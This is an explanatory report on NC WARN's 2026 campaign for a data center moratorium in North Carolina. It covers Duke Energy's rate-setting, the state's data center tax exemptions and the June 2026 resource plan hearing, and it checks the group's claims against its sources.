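# NC WARN's November 2026 ads urging North Carolina's governor to freeze data center development

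## The advocacy group, the utility and the regulators

On 10 November 2026 NC WARN, a climate and energy group in Durham, North Carolina, announced statewide ads urging Governor Josh Stein to freeze data center development for two years. Data centers are buildings full of computer servers that run AI and other online services. The group's news release, *Statewide Ads Press NC Governor to Freeze Data Center Development* (Heilman, 2026), also called the freeze a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building a kind of development.

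The ads address the governor, but much of the dispute behind them concerns Duke Energy, the state's dominant electric utility, and the state regulators that decide what Duke may build and how much it may charge.

### NC WARN

NC WARN stands for North Carolina Waste Awareness and Reduction Network. The group began in 1988, and Jim Warren, who studied business administration and accounting at the University of North Carolina, has been its executive director since 1993, according to NC WARN's *Our Board*. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts. It may press officials on policy but may not campaign for or against candidates.

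Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Nc Warn Incorporated* show that NC WARN took in $2.42 million in 2024, 97% of it from contributions, and spent $1.95 million, including $140,787 in pay for Warren. Its revenue in 2011 was about $661,000. The published figures do not include donors' names.

NC WARN's *About Us* describes the group's work as "watch-dogging Duke Energy practices" and building public pressure for a quick shift to renewable power and energy efficiency. The group's long-term goal is for North Carolina to get all its energy from in-state renewable sources. It counts the fight against a toxic waste landfill in Warren County among its early campaigns. In 2018, it joined a dozen other organizations in a federal civil rights complaint over permits for the Atlantic Coast Pipeline, a proposed gas line.

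NC WARN's best-known dispute with Duke was over selling solar power to a church. In December 2014 the group agreed to install solar panels on the roof of Faith Community Church in Greensboro, keep ownership of them and sell the church the electricity for 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, less than Duke charged. It then asked the Utilities Commission, the state's electricity regulator, to rule that the arrangement was legal. In 2016 the Commission decided that NC WARN was acting as an unauthorized utility. It ordered the group to refund the church and fined it $200 for each day of service, but offered to waive the fine if the group made the refunds and stopped selling electricity.

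In *State of NC ex rel. Utils. Comm'n v. N.C. Waste Awareness* (2017), the North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld the order 2–1. The majority reasoned that other sellers could use the same arrangement to take Duke's customers, including large businesses. The dissenting judge objected that panels serving one customer on that customer's own property do not serve "the public", as the legal definition of a utility requires. The state Supreme Court upheld the ruling in May 2018 without giving reasons. Chapelboro's *North Carolina Court Upholds Group's Solar Power Violation* quotes Warren accusing Duke of "stifling the growth of cheaper, clean solar power" and a Duke spokesman calling the Commission's original decision "absolutely correct".

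In a later case, the town of Carrboro, near Chapel Hill, sued Duke in December 2024, alleging that its executives had misled the public about climate change for decades and that the town was paying for the damage through road repairs and stormwater costs. NC WARN paid the town's lawyer, the mayor told reporters (Floodlight, *North Carolina town sues Duke Energy for climate 'deception'*). Judge Mark Davis dismissed the suit in February 2026, calling the claims "clearly nonjusticiable", or unfit for a court to decide (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Rejects Novel Climate Case Against North Carolina Utility*, 2026). Duke told Guajardo (2026) that the ruling let it stay focused on safe and reliable service.

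Carrboro did not appeal. NC WARN's *Town Opts Not to Appeal in Climate Deception Lawsuit* (2026) says that the judge had left the matter to other branches of government and that the town would now turn to Governor Stein. NC WARN was already asking supporters in November 2025 to email the governor about Duke's fossil fuel plans (NC WARN, 2025). The data center campaign therefore continued an older effort to get from the governor what the group had failed to get from the Commission and the courts.

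### Duke Energy

Charlotte-based Duke Energy serves North Carolina through two subsidiaries, Duke Energy Carolinas and Duke Energy Progress, whose merger it hopes to complete at the end of 2026. State law bars anyone else from selling electricity to customers in each subsidiary's territory. Other utilities serve the rest of the state. The North Carolina Utilities Commission's *Electricity* lists 32 customer-owned cooperatives, 76 municipal systems and one investor-owned utility besides Duke's two.

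The traditional argument for this monopoly is that competing companies would build duplicate plants and lines, and would serve profitable areas while leaving expensive ones without affordable service. Duke accepts what the North Carolina Court of Appeals called "the obligation to serve all customers" in exchange for its protected territory, and the Commission sets its rates and terms of service.

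Duke must serve customers in its territory who apply for power, so it cannot turn away a data center merely because the neighbors dislike the project, and it must plan to have enough power when the data center arrives. That duty does not require Duke to recruit data centers, and NC WARN's complaint is largely about Duke's recruitment of them.

### The Utilities Commission and the Public Staff

The five-member Utilities Commission approves Duke's rates, power plants and long-range plans. It grew out of a board the state created in 1891 to oversee railroads, steamboats and telegraph companies, according to WHQR (2026). Its task is to secure adequate, reliable service at reasonable rates while leaving the utility a reasonable profit.

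The North Carolina Utilities Commission works much like a court, hearing witnesses and issuing written orders. Parties can appeal its decisions in general rate cases directly to the state Supreme Court, but the justices do not reverse an order simply because they would have weighed the evidence differently. For example, on 22 May 2026, in *State of North Carolina ex rel. North Carolina Utilities Commission* (FindLaw), they upheld rate increases that the Commission had granted Duke in 2023. Josh Stein, the state's attorney general at the time, was one of the parties challenging those increases.

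The Commission regulates utilities, so a company that only buys power does not need its permission to build or run a data center. The Commission can, however, set what a data center pays Duke for electricity, and it can approve or refuse a plant that Duke wants to build to serve one. It does not set the retail rates of cooperatives and municipal systems. Ending the territorial monopoly would take an act of the legislature.

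The Public Staff, which the legislature created in 1977, represents customers in cases before the Commission. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Office of executive director; Public Staff, structure and function* places it outside the Commission's control. Its lawyers, accountants and engineers investigate a utility's requests, take part in every case that affects rates or service, and recommend what the Commission should do. They don't decide cases, but they can appeal if they lose. The law also has them consider whether the state will have an adequate supply of energy, so the Public Staff does not always side with Duke's critics. In the church solar case, its attorneys defended the Commission's order against NC WARN.

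### Hyperscale data centers and megawatts

A large load is a single customer, such as a factory or data center, whose electricity demand is big enough to affect what the utility must build. The largest data centers are called hyperscale. They are buildings or campuses of servers, often built for AI, that can draw as much power as a city.

Utilities measure such demand in megawatts. One megawatt is a million watts, and a customer drawing one megawatt for a month, or about 730 hours, uses 730,000 kilowatt-hours. If a household uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, a round figure for illustration, that is enough for 730 households. A 100-megawatt data center running around the clock would then use as much electricity as 73,000 households, and a 1,000-megawatt campus as much as 730,000.

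These are monthly averages. Households use far more electricity on a freezing morning than on a mild afternoon, and a utility has to build enough capacity for the freezing morning. The conversion therefore overstates how many homes a plant can supply when demand is highest.

On 16 November 2026, six days after NC WARN announced its ads, the Commission ruled on Duke's latest long-range plan for which plants to build and close. North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) listed near-term actions that include about 2,730 megawatts of combined-cycle gas plants, which reuse their waste heat to make more power, and about 1,111 megawatts of simpler gas turbines. They also include up to 2,300 megawatts of solar power, more batteries and later closing dates for some coal units.

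### How a new power plant reaches household bills

Duke first estimates future electricity demand in a load forecast. It bases its resource plan on that forecast, and the Commission reviews the plan every two years. To build a new plant, Duke applies to the Commission for a certificate, and the Commission approves an estimate of the construction cost. Duke then raises money from shareholders and lenders and builds the plant.

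Customers may begin paying before the plant produces any power. A provision that legislators added in 2025 requires the Commission to pass on financing costs during construction for baseload plants, which are meant to run most of the time. It applies if the Commission finds that customers will save money over the life of the plant and that Duke spent prudently. For gas plants, it covers construction costs only through 2033.

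The rest of the cost arrives through a rate case, in which Duke asks the Commission to add the plant to its rate base, the value of the assets on which it may earn a regulated profit. Under North Carolina General Assembly's *How rates fixed*, the main rate-setting statute, the Commission generally counts property that is "used and useful" or soon will be, and subtracts whatever customers have already paid off. It then works out how much money Duke needs to collect in a year:

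**Revenue requirement = rate base × allowed return + depreciation + operating costs + taxes**

Depreciation is the yearly repayment of what the plant cost to build. The allowed return covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. In orders of 16 November 2026, the Commission allowed Duke's shareholders a 9.8% return, assuming they supply 53% of the capital, according to secwatch.observer's *NCUC approves Duke Energy Carolinas and Progress rate settlements with 9.8% ROE* (2026), an automated summary of a Duke securities filing.

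The example below applies those two real figures to an imaginary $1 billion plant. The other figures are illustrative: 5% interest on the borrowed 47%, a 40-year life, $20 million a year in operating costs and a 23% income tax rate. The example leaves out fuel, which Duke recovers through a separate charge.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return to shareholders | $530 million × 9.8% | $51.9 million |
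| Return to lenders | $470 million × 5% | $23.5 million |
| Depreciation | $1 billion ÷ 40 years | $25.0 million |
| Operating costs | assumed | $20.0 million |
| Income tax on the shareholders' return | $51.9 million ÷ 0.77 − $51.9 million | $15.5 million |
| **Revenue requirement** | | **about $136 million** |

If Duke collects this evenly on sales of 50 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the plant adds about 0.27 cents to each kilowatt-hour, or $2.72 a month for a household that uses 1,000. The charge shrinks as customers pay off the plant. After 20 years, the rate base has fallen to $500 million and the return on it has halved.

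In practice the Commission divides costs among classes of customers (residential, commercial and industrial, lighting) according to what each class costs to serve, with adjustments. Households have long paid less than their full share, and businesses have made up much of the difference. In the 2023 orders the Commission narrowed that gap by 10%, rather than the 25% or more that industrial customers wanted, because it feared a sudden jump for other customers. The November 2026 orders will raise residential rates by an average of 3.7% over two years, according to company figures in *Duke Energy rates are going up next year* (Turner, 2026).

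### Why a utility wants new demand, and when other customers gain

The formula lets Duke recover its operating costs without profit, so it collects $20 million for $20 million of repairs. If it puts $1 billion into a plant, its shareholders get their money back and also earn about $52 million in the first year and, on the assumptions above, roughly $1.06 billion over 40 years. The two subsidiaries have North Carolina rate bases of about $25.7 billion and $17.8 billion, on which shareholders would earn around $2.3 billion a year at the allowed rate.

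A utility with steady or falling demand has trouble adding to that base, because it has to persuade the Commission that customers need the plant. Large new customers create that need, and NC WARN bases its case on this, arguing that Duke recruits data centers to justify new gas and nuclear plants.

The incentive is real but limited. Part of the 9.8% pays investors for money they could have invested elsewhere, so an extra plant makes shareholders better off only if the allowed return exceeds what they would have accepted. The Commission can also refuse a plant or disallow spending it finds imprudent. The incentive also isn't evidence that any particular forecast is wrong.

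New demand can also lower bills, because many of a utility's costs are fixed. The utility owes the same amount on a plant or power line however much customers use it. A hypothetical utility with $5 billion a year in fixed costs and sales of 50 billion kilowatt-hours would have a fixed cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center drawing about 570 megawatts around the clock would add 5 billion kilowatt-hours. If existing plants and lines could supply it, and it paid the same rate as everyone else, the fixed cost would fall to about 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for every customer.

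Robert Josey, the Public Staff's attorney in the church solar case, relied on a related argument about large customers leaving Duke. MarketBeat's *Court sees if church solar panels break electricity monopoly* (2018) reported that regulators feared rival solar sellers would lure away the utility's big commercial and industrial customers and force it to raise rates on those who stayed.

The saving depends on how much the utility has to build. In the hypothetical case, new plants and lines costing $500 million a year would cancel it exactly, and at $1 billion a year the fixed cost would rise to 10.9 cents. Even then, a rate that charges the data center for the costs it adds can protect other customers, provided the data center stays long enough to pay them. If it closes early or never reaches its promised size, other customers may have to pay for plants built to serve it. Regulators try to limit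 that risk with a large-load tariff, a set of rates and contract terms that applies only to very large customers.

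## How North Carolina courted data centers, 2025 to spring 2026

On 4 June 2025 Governor Stein announced that Amazon planned to spend $10 billion on a cloud computing and AI campus in Richmond County. The North Carolina Office of the Governor promised at least 500 new jobs in *Governor Stein Announces Amazon Plans to Invest $10 Billion in North Carolina* (2025), where Stein called the investment "among the largest in state history" and said the state would "continue to attract top technology companies like Amazon".

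Duke Energy had worked with the county on the site for years and completed a program there in 2019 to make it ready for development, according to Axios' *Amazon to invest $10 billion into AI data centers in North Carolina* (2025). That was well before the AI boom, so it shows Duke recruiting large customers in general rather than AI data centers in particular.

The evening before the announcement, county commissioners approved 20 years of cash grants to Amazon. Amazon will pay its property taxes and can then get back up to 50% of the tax on land and buildings and up to 65% of the tax on vehicles and equipment. The county would keep the rest. To receive the grants, Amazon must meet thresholds for jobs and investment, Fortune (2025) reported. County manager Bryan Land told the commissioners that the project would also bring upgrades to water, wastewater and fiber-optic lines at a cost "of zero"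 to county taxpayers.

The project promises only one job for every $20 million invested, although construction would temporarily employ far more people. North Carolina Office of the Governor's *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026), a memo from April 2026, acknowledges that a data center usually brings far fewer jobs than a factory of similar cost or electricity use. It argues for accepting one anyway because some parts of the state cannot support large numbers of new jobs and have few other chances to attract such a large investment.

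### The "damn excited" remark

Stein's best-known comment on Amazon's investment, "We are damn excited," is missing from his formal announcement of the project. Heilman links it to a Richmond Observer report that quotes it in the headline. Stein probably said it on 4 June, when officials unveiled the project at Cole Auditorium, an event described in Jack Radio's *Rockingham Lands $10 Billion Amazon AI Data Center, Bringing 500-Plus Jobs* (2025).

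NC WARN later built a video ad around the line, and in its release it counted Stein among those who "celebrated the influx" of data centers into the state. The remark alone is weak support for that claim because it concerned one project. The formal announcement is better evidence because in it Stein presented Amazon as one of a series of technology companies he wanted the state to attract.

### What the state's tax exemptions cost

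Axios reported that the state had approved no incentives for Amazon when Stein made his announcement, and CityView, a local news outlet, wrote in 2026 that the project includes no state funding. Both were describing aid that the state awards project by project. North Carolina also exempts data centers from sales tax if they meet certain conditions, including a minimum investment that a $10 billion campus would easily meet.

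According to WFAE (2026), Charlotte's public radio station, the first tax exemption dates from 2006, when the state was trying to attract large technology companies, and required an investment of at least $250 million. Google opened a data center in Lenoir the following year. The legislature widened the tax break in 2015.

The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026) lists the current conditions for the exemptions. Private investors must put at least $75 million into land and buildings within five years. The operator must also certify that it meets a wage standard, which varies by county, and provides health insurance for full-time staff. The law sets no minimum number of jobs, whereas Virginia requires 50 and Illinois 20.

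Qualifying data centers paid no sales tax on electricity or equipment, including servers, software, generators, transformers and cooling systems. The tax is usually about 7%, with 4.75 percentage points going to the state and the rest to local governments, so the exemption saves a buyer about $70 million on every $1 billion of equipment.

Nobody knows exactly what the exemptions cost. A company tells the Commerce Department once, in advance, what it plans to invest. It never has to report what it spent or how much tax it avoided, and it has to prove that it qualifies only if the Department of Revenue audits it. Commerce approved 37 applications between 2015 and 2025. Legislative staff estimated in 2015 that the exemption would cost $4 million a year.

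In April 2026 Commerce produced a new estimate from industry data. For electricity, it used the example of a 50-megawatt data center running at an average of 75% of capacity. Such a center uses about 330 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $20 million from Duke, so the exemption would save it $1.4 million a year. For equipment, Commerce assumed that each megawatt of capacity needs $3.5 million to $5.3 million of exempt purchases, and that operators replace about 13% of their equipment each year. It then applied these figures to data centers already running and to those that companies had proposed or begun building by December 2025.

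| Exempt purchases | Existing data centers (about 800 megawatts) | Planned data centers (6,300 megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $20 million a year | $160 million a year |
| Replacement equipment | $25–37 million a year | $205–308 million a year |
| Equipment bought during construction | not estimated | $1.5–2.3 billion in total |

The governor's office rounded the yearly totals to $50 million now and $450 million if companies build everything planned. It called this state revenue, but Commerce had used the full 7% rate, so nearly a third of the money would go to local governments.

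The figure for existing data centers is more reliable, though it assumes that all of them qualify. The larger figure depends on projects that may never be built, some of which were only early proposals. It also isn't a forecast of what repeal would raise, because some companies would build elsewhere if they had to pay the tax. A report commissioned by Georgia's state auditors found that 70% of the data centers there would have come without an exemption. If North Carolina is similar, most of the tax break goes to companies that would have come anyway, but the state would still lose some projects if it repealed the exemption.

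### Executive Order 23 and the task force

On 26 August 2025, less than three months after the Amazon announcement, Stein took his first formal step on electricity demand by signing Executive Order 23, which created the North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force. Its chairs are Reid Wilson, the state's environmental quality secretary, and Kyle Hall, a state representative. Stein asked the task force how the state could keep power affordable as demand grew and federal support for clean energy shrank (North Carolina Office of the Governor, 2025: *Governor Stein Establishes Energy Policy Task Force to Promote Energy Affordability*).

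With the order, the governor's office began to treat data centers as a possible cost to other customers, though the order did nothing to slow them. The North Carolina Office of the Governor's page *North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force* lists AI data centers among the sources of new demand and warns that such demand "may lead to higher utility bills for families".

Stein was more direct in January 2026, when he joined federal officials and other governors in a statement about PJM, which runs the wholesale power market for 67 million people in 13 states. PJM holds auctions to secure enough power plants for future years, and growing demand from data centers can raise the price that all customers pay. The statement called for a two-year cap on auction prices and for new data centers to pay more of the cost of the capacity they need. WFAE's *Gov. Stein joins federal officials to pressure data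 centers* (2026) reported that Stein reiterated his commitment to making data centers "pay their fair share" for electricity.

Few North Carolinians stood to benefit from a cap on PJM's auction because, as NCLCV's *Stein Joins Governors for Affordable Clean Energy* pointed out, only the northeast of the state belongs to PJM. NCLCV, an advocacy group, welcomed the statement and urged Stein to extend the same protection to everyone else. Duke's territory has no such auction, so the Utilities Commission would have to protect customers there through Duke's rates.

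The task force addressed that problem in its interim report of 15 February 2026. It recommended considering a large-load tariff. It also looked at "bring your own capacity", where data centers arrange the new power supply they need, and load flexibility, where they use less power when the grid is under strain. Other recommendations covered reporting energy and water use and reviewing the tax exemptions, including whether the state could tie them to its energy goals.

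These proposals would set terms for companies that still wanted to build data centers in North Carolina. In his response, Stein thanked the task force and spoke of "dependable, sustainable, and affordable power" (North Carolina Office of the Governor, 2026). The task force then modeled future demand and its cost, and the governor's office published the results later in the year.

### The proposal to end the tax breaks

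In April 2026 Stein asked the task force to recommend overhauling or repealing the exemptions. He said in a statement that "we lived in an entirely different world" when the state created them (WFAE, 2026).

The memo his office sent the task force gave arguments for and against repealing the tax break. Repeal would free money for other uses in a tight budget, but it could also drive away investment in a sector that had supplied a significant part of the country's recent economic growth. Almost all data center companies, however, had said they cared most about how quickly they could get power, which a tax break does not speed up.

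The memo also included an option to keep the exemptions but attach conditions, such as requiring data centers to accept a large-load tariff or supply their own power. The governor's office expected that such conditions would not deter the largest technology companies, which had already signed a federal pledge to pay the full cost of their energy. Because of that pledge, the conditions might also change little, and they would matter most for smaller companies that had not made it.

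North Carolina was one of about seven states whose tax breaks for data centers had no scheduled end or phaseout. At least 32 states offered such breaks, and about 25 had scheduled an end or a phaseout. Several states were reconsidering theirs. Georgia's Senate had voted to end the state's exemption for new data centers, while Ohio's governor had vetoed a repeal. Kansas and Michigan had recently expanded their tax breaks, but with environmental conditions.

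Stein had allies in the Republican-controlled legislature. In April, two Republicans and a Democrat introduced House Bill 1213 to repeal the exemption, and House leaders sent it to the Finance Committee, WFAE (2026) reported. House Speaker Destin Hall said that data centers should pay the same taxes as other businesses. Senate leader Phil Berger spoke more cautiously of at least reviewing the exemptions. By mid-May, the exemption for electricity was the only one still under discussion in the two leaders' budget talks, according to WFAE (2026).

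Stein kept asking for more, and in June his office was discussing with lawmakers a four-part plan that would have ended the electricity exemption at the close of 2026 and eventually the rest of the package, WFAE (2026) reported. E&E News' *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan* gave 2032 as the date for full repeal. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told E&E News that the plan "sends a signal that North Carolina is closed for business".

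Senate Bill 257, which Stein signed on 7 July 2026, repealed the electricity exemption and kept the one for equipment, according to EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026). Legislative leaders had already agreed on the repeal. A second bill delayed the tax for data centers until the first billing period starting on or after 6 August.

Data centers lost the electricity exemption almost five months earlier than Stein had proposed, but they kept the more valuable equipment exemption, which still has no end date. By Commerce's estimates, equipment accounts for roughly 55% to 65% of the yearly cost of the exemptions, and for all of the $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion that companies would save while building the planned data centers.

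### Whether Stein "retreated"

NC WARN said in its November release that Stein "has retreated on publicly praising A.I. data centers" as opposition has grown. The release doesn't date the change or quote any later statement by him, but his public language did shift. In June 2025 he talked about jobs, investment and staying at the forefront of AI. By January 2026 he was talking about fair shares, and in April he argued that the conditions that had justified the state's tax break no longer held.

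The reason is harder to establish. Public opposition was substantial by March 2026, when an Elon University poll found that 44% of North Carolinians opposed a data center in their community and 24% supported one, CityView reported. But Stein had set up the task force seven months before that poll, and the expected growth in demand gave him reason to worry about household bills whether or not data centers were popular.

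Stein's administration also continued to welcome data centers. His commerce secretary, Lee Lilley, told CityView that if a community wanted a data center and had the water and power for it, "we're here to help". The state's economic plan, released in spring 2026, proposed a toolkit to help local governments judge the economic and environmental effects of data centers, which leaves the choice to those governments. In August, Lilley was still arguing that the state needed to take advantage of the AI boom, according to *NC commerce secretary says state needs to capitalize on AI boom* (Laissle, 2026).

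"Retreated" therefore fairly describes Stein's tone, but it leaves out what he did about costs. He asked for the repeal of a tax break worth about $50 million a year and signed a law ending part of it, and in July he pressed Duke to honor a federal pledge that data centers would pay for their own power. In a letter of 25 June 2026, NC WARN (2026) thanked Stein for calling for an end to the electricity exemption and for speaking out against Duke's latest rate increases, but told him that he "must go much further" and stop Duke from recruiting data centers. Neither the task force's recommendations nor the tax plan would have stopped that recruitment.

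## The June 2026 hearing and the first call for a moratorium

NC WARN's lawyer, Mathew Quinn, questioned Duke Energy's executives about data center recruiting on 9 June 2026, the day the Utilities Commission opened its hearing on Duke's resource plan. By 25 June NC WARN was using testimony from the hearing to call for a statewide moratorium on new data centers.

### What Duke proposed to build

Duke filed the plan on 1 October 2025. It looks 15 years ahead and lists what Duke wants to do in the next two years. The two-year list matters most for now because it covers the plants for which Duke would soon seek certificates.

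The table draws on Duke Energy's (2025) announcement of the plan and on *Analyzing Duke Energy's 2025/26 Proposed Carbon Plan* by NCSEA, a North Carolina clean energy association.

| Resource | Duke's proposal |
|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plants | Five units, 6,825 megawatts by 2033 |
| Gas turbines for peak demand | Seven units, 2,825 megawatts by 2032 |
| Solar | 4,000 megawatts by 2034 |
| Batteries | 5,600 megawatts by 2034 |
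| Nuclear | Possibly a new plant in 2037, at one of two sites |
| Wind | None through 2040 |
| Coal | Two to four more years for units that can also burn gas |

NC WARN's description of this as an expansion of fossil fuels and nuclear power leaves out the solar and battery targets, which add up to about as many megawatts as the gas plants. Solar panels produce nothing at night, however, and batteries only store power made elsewhere. Duke also had not committed to a new nuclear plant. Its chief executive, Harry Sideris, told investors in February 2026 that the company wanted ways to limit the financial risk before it decided, according to AlphaStreet's *Duke Energy Corporation Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

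Duke attributed the need for new plants to the economic success of the Carolinas, and expected the plan to raise bills by an average of 2.1% a year over the coming decade, less than inflation. It said companies had announced $19 billion of investment in North Carolina during 2025, "most of which" was for new factories. Most of the projects may have been factories, but more than half of the money was for Amazon's $10 billion data center campus, which Business NC counted in the same total.

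### The $63 billion figure

NC WARN's cost estimate for the expansion is harder to check. *Scandal at Duke Energy Hearing Kills the Case* (Warren, 2026), a statement issued during the hearing, put it at $63 billion, and the group has since repeated the number without showing its calculation. Two months earlier, *Duke Energy Recruits Data Centers to NC Using Millions of Customer Dollars* (NC WARN, 2026) said Duke would add $60 billion to its rates in the Carolinas over four years. That figure appears to cover all of Duke's investment there, including power lines, solar farms and batteries.

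NC WARN's $63 billion figure may come from Duke's five-year capital plan, which totals $103 billion across all of Duke's states. Duke announced the plan in February 2026 with its fourth-quarter 2025 results, and NC WARN's June letter to Governor Stein links to the investor presentation of those results. Fortune (2026) reported that about 60% of the plan is for power generation, which comes to roughly $62 billion but includes plants outside the Carolinas. If NC WARN instead used the Carolinas' share of the whole plan, its figure includes spending on the grid. Either way, $63 billion would overstate what Duke plans to spend on gas and nuclear plants in the Carolinas over those five years. Without NC WARN's calculation, the figure is at best a rough guide to the scale of Duke's building program.

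### The evidence that Duke recruits data centers

Warren's statement relies heavily on a remark by Sideris, who, according to Warren, boasted to investors of a team working "7 days a week, 24 hours a day" on "how do we get these things signed quicker?" NC WARN inserted "recruiting" in brackets before "team", and in its letter to Stein it also replaced "these things" with "data centers". NC WARN does not say when Sideris made the remark, which is not in AlphaStreet's transcript of the February call. Without these changes, the remark describes an effort to sign contracts quickly, possibly with companies that had approached Duke themselves.

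Duke's chief financial officer, Brian Savoy, was more explicit in the February call, telling analysts that Duke was "partnering with our states to attract hyperscale customers to our service territories". Duke's work with other industries goes back further. Axios' *Duke Energy's influence grows in recruiting new business to North Carolina* (2024) reported that manufacturers' rising energy needs had made the utility more important in winning new factories.

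Warren said Kendal Bowman, Duke's North Carolina president, confirmed at the hearing that the company was recruiting just as aggressively in the state. WHQR's *At state hearing, Duke Energy faces questions over its role* (2026) gives a milder account of the first day. Quinn said Duke had run a campaign to bring economic development, including data centers, into the state. Bowman answered that data centers were not the only reason demand was rising and pointed to population growth, which Duke expected to account for about a third of new demand. The article does not mention her confirming round-the-clock recruiting, but she may have done so on another day, since the hearing continued into the following week.

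Savoy's comment shows that Duke recruits data centers. NC WARN has much weaker evidence about who pays for the recruiting. In April it said that Duke spends "millions of customer dollars every year" on it, but gave no exact amount and cited no accounts. Customers pay for recruiting staff only if the Commission lets Duke include the cost in its rates, so NC WARN would need to show what the Commission allowed as well as what Duke spent. By 25 June, NC WARN had changed the phrase to "millions of public dollars annually" (*Data Center Scandal Grows*, 2026), which sounds like tax money.

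Part of NC WARN's April complaint was that Duke's latest report to regulators on the data centers it expected was not open about Duke's part in attracting them. *Developments on How Duke Energy Integrates Data Centers* (Adams, Simon and Josey, 2025) explained that the Commission has required Duke to report on major new loads twice a year since 2025. A list of expected customers would not by itself show which of them Duke had sought out.

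### Duke's explanation

Duke argues that its existing customers benefit when it brings in new ones. Bill Norton, a company spokesman, told Guajardo that "spreading fixed costs over a wider customer base" can lower costs over time. Duke also said it offers no energy incentives to attract data centers.

Sideris told investors in February that Duke's contracts protect other customers. Data centers must pay for a minimum amount of power, put up money in advance and pay a charge if they leave early. They also agree to let Duke cut their supply for about 50 hours a year, when they can switch to their own backup generators. He told Fortune that developers care most about speed and accept the interruptions to connect sooner.

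By February, Duke had contracts for about 4,500 megawatts of data center demand across all its states, and Sideris said those projects had zoning approval and were under construction. The total had reached 7,600 megawatts by the time of a later E&E News *Q&A*.

Strong enough contract terms would resolve the worry that households will pay for plants built for data centers. But NC WARN objects to the recruiting itself, arguing that Duke profits from building and so has a reason to seek customers who require it. Duke's message to investors supports that argument. Sideris said the $103 billion plan would increase the assets on which Duke earns a return by 9.6% a year, and that he expected profits to grow faster from 2028 as data centers began to draw power.

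### The proposal for a one-year pause

NC WARN credited its call for a moratorium to the Public Staff. According to Warren, the Public Staff recommended that the Commission pause new data centers for one year and scrutinize the contracts of any that came later. He also said a Public Staff witness had accused Duke of putting shareholders ahead of ratepayers by signing large customers overzealously.

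NC WARN has described the source of the proposal in different ways. Warren's first statement attributed it to the Public Staff as a whole. The news release of 25 June attributed it to "an expert with" the agency, and the letter that NC WARN sent Stein the same day used both descriptions. The letter also attributed the comment about shareholders to the same expert. None of the three documents names the witness or quotes the proposal, but the statement and the letter give timestamps in videos of the hearing.

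Those accounts also do not explain whether a project with a signed contract could go ahead during the pause, or whether the pause would end after a year even if the Commission had not finished writing new rules. The Commission does not license data centers, so to impose a pause it would presumably have had to stop Duke from signing contracts with them or connecting them. Developers could still have prepared sites and sought local approval.

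A witness answering questions may go further than the agency's formal position. The Public Staff had filed written testimony before the hearing, and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's summary, *NC Public Staff Finds Duke Is Jumping the Gun on Gas Buildout* (2026), does not mention a pause on data centers among the agency's recommendations. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Public Staff asked in Duke's rate cases for a tariff on large loads, which it defined as 25 megawatts or more. The agency wanted the Commission to set the rules before Duke signed more contracts, according to Electricity Forum's *North Carolina Advocates Urge Utilities to Create Data-Center T&D Rates*. A one-year pause would give the Commission time to do so, but wanting better terms for data centers does not imply that the agency wanted fewer of them.

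NC WARN's own demand later grew:

| | Public Staff proposal, as Warren reported it | NC WARN's letter, 25 June | NC WARN's later petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would act | Utilities Commission | Governor | Governor |
| Length | One year | Not stated | Two years |
| What it would cover | New data centers | New data centers | Development and approval of all new and proposed data centers |

The witness's proposal therefore lends some support to a short halt while regulators write rules, but it is not an endorsement of the two-year freeze that NC WARN later advertised.

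### Powers's case for local solar and batteries

NC WARN also offered the Commission an alternative to Duke's plants. Its expert witness, Bill Powers, a mechanical engineer from San Diego, argued that solar panels on roofs, parking areas and unused land, combined with batteries, could replace the state's coal and gas plants and avoid the need for new ones. NC WARN said his evidence showed this would be much cheaper and quicker than building gas or nuclear plants.

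Powers has argued for years that local solar power costs less and is more reliable than power from distant solar farms that need long transmission lines. He made this case for North Carolina in *North Carolina Clean Path 2025* (Powers, 2017), a report for NC WARN, and again before the Commission in 2022.

NC WARN told Stein that Duke "chose not to challenge" Powers's evidence at the hearing, and the accompanying news release said that his testimony "proves" the potential of local solar. A party can decline to cross-examine a witness without accepting the testimony, and Duke also had until 14 May to submit written rebuttals to the other parties' testimony. NC WARN itself objected in *Distributed Solar Plus Storage Ignored* (2022) that the Commission had initially refused to let Powers and others summarize their evidence in person after nobody cross-examined them.

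The main technical difficulty is winter. Sideris told Fortune that Duke has plenty of power almost all the time but runs short on very cold mornings and very hot afternoons. Before sunrise, batteries would have to supply power stored the day before. Duke has proposed combined-cycle gas units of about 1,365 megawatts, and one of them could produce roughly 19,000 megawatt-hours during a 14-hour winter night. Four-hour batteries with the same output would hold about 5,500. Matching the gas plant all night would take three and a half times as many batteries, and enough solar panels to charge them on a short winter day. Replacing a gas turbine that runs only a few hours at peak demand would be much easier.

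Having enough roofs and parking lots for the panels does not show whether such a system could meet demand through a cold week, or what it would cost. Powers's case for more batteries is stronger. NC WARN reported that a Public Staff witness also thought Duke had underestimated the potential of batteries, though that is a much weaker claim than saying they could replace every coal and gas plant.

WFDD's *Clean energy advocates reel as NC regulators hit pause on solar* (2026) reported that the Commission had ordered Duke to defer new solar purchases until it ruled on the resource plan, and that the order held up 770 megawatts Duke had intended to approve in 2026.

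### The letter to Stein

On 25 June NC WARN wrote to Governor Stein in *As Data Center Scandal Grows, You Must Ban Duke Energy Monopoly* (2026), a letter signed by Warren and copied to Attorney General Jeff Jackson. NC WARN demanded that Stein challenge Duke's practice of raising rates to build plants the group considers unneeded, stop Duke from recruiting data centers into its territory, and implement a statewide moratorium on new data centers.

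Under the recruiting ban, data centers could still come on their own, and Duke would have to serve them. The moratorium would hold up every new project, including those Duke had not recruited.

NC WARN said it went to Stein because the Commission would not rule for at least six months and had traditionally been "heavily biased in favor of Duke Energy". The Commission ruled in less than five months. WSOC-TV's *Commissioner barred from Duke Energy planning vote due to absences* (2026) reported that Commissioner Donald van der Vaart could not take part in the ruling because he had missed the hearings.

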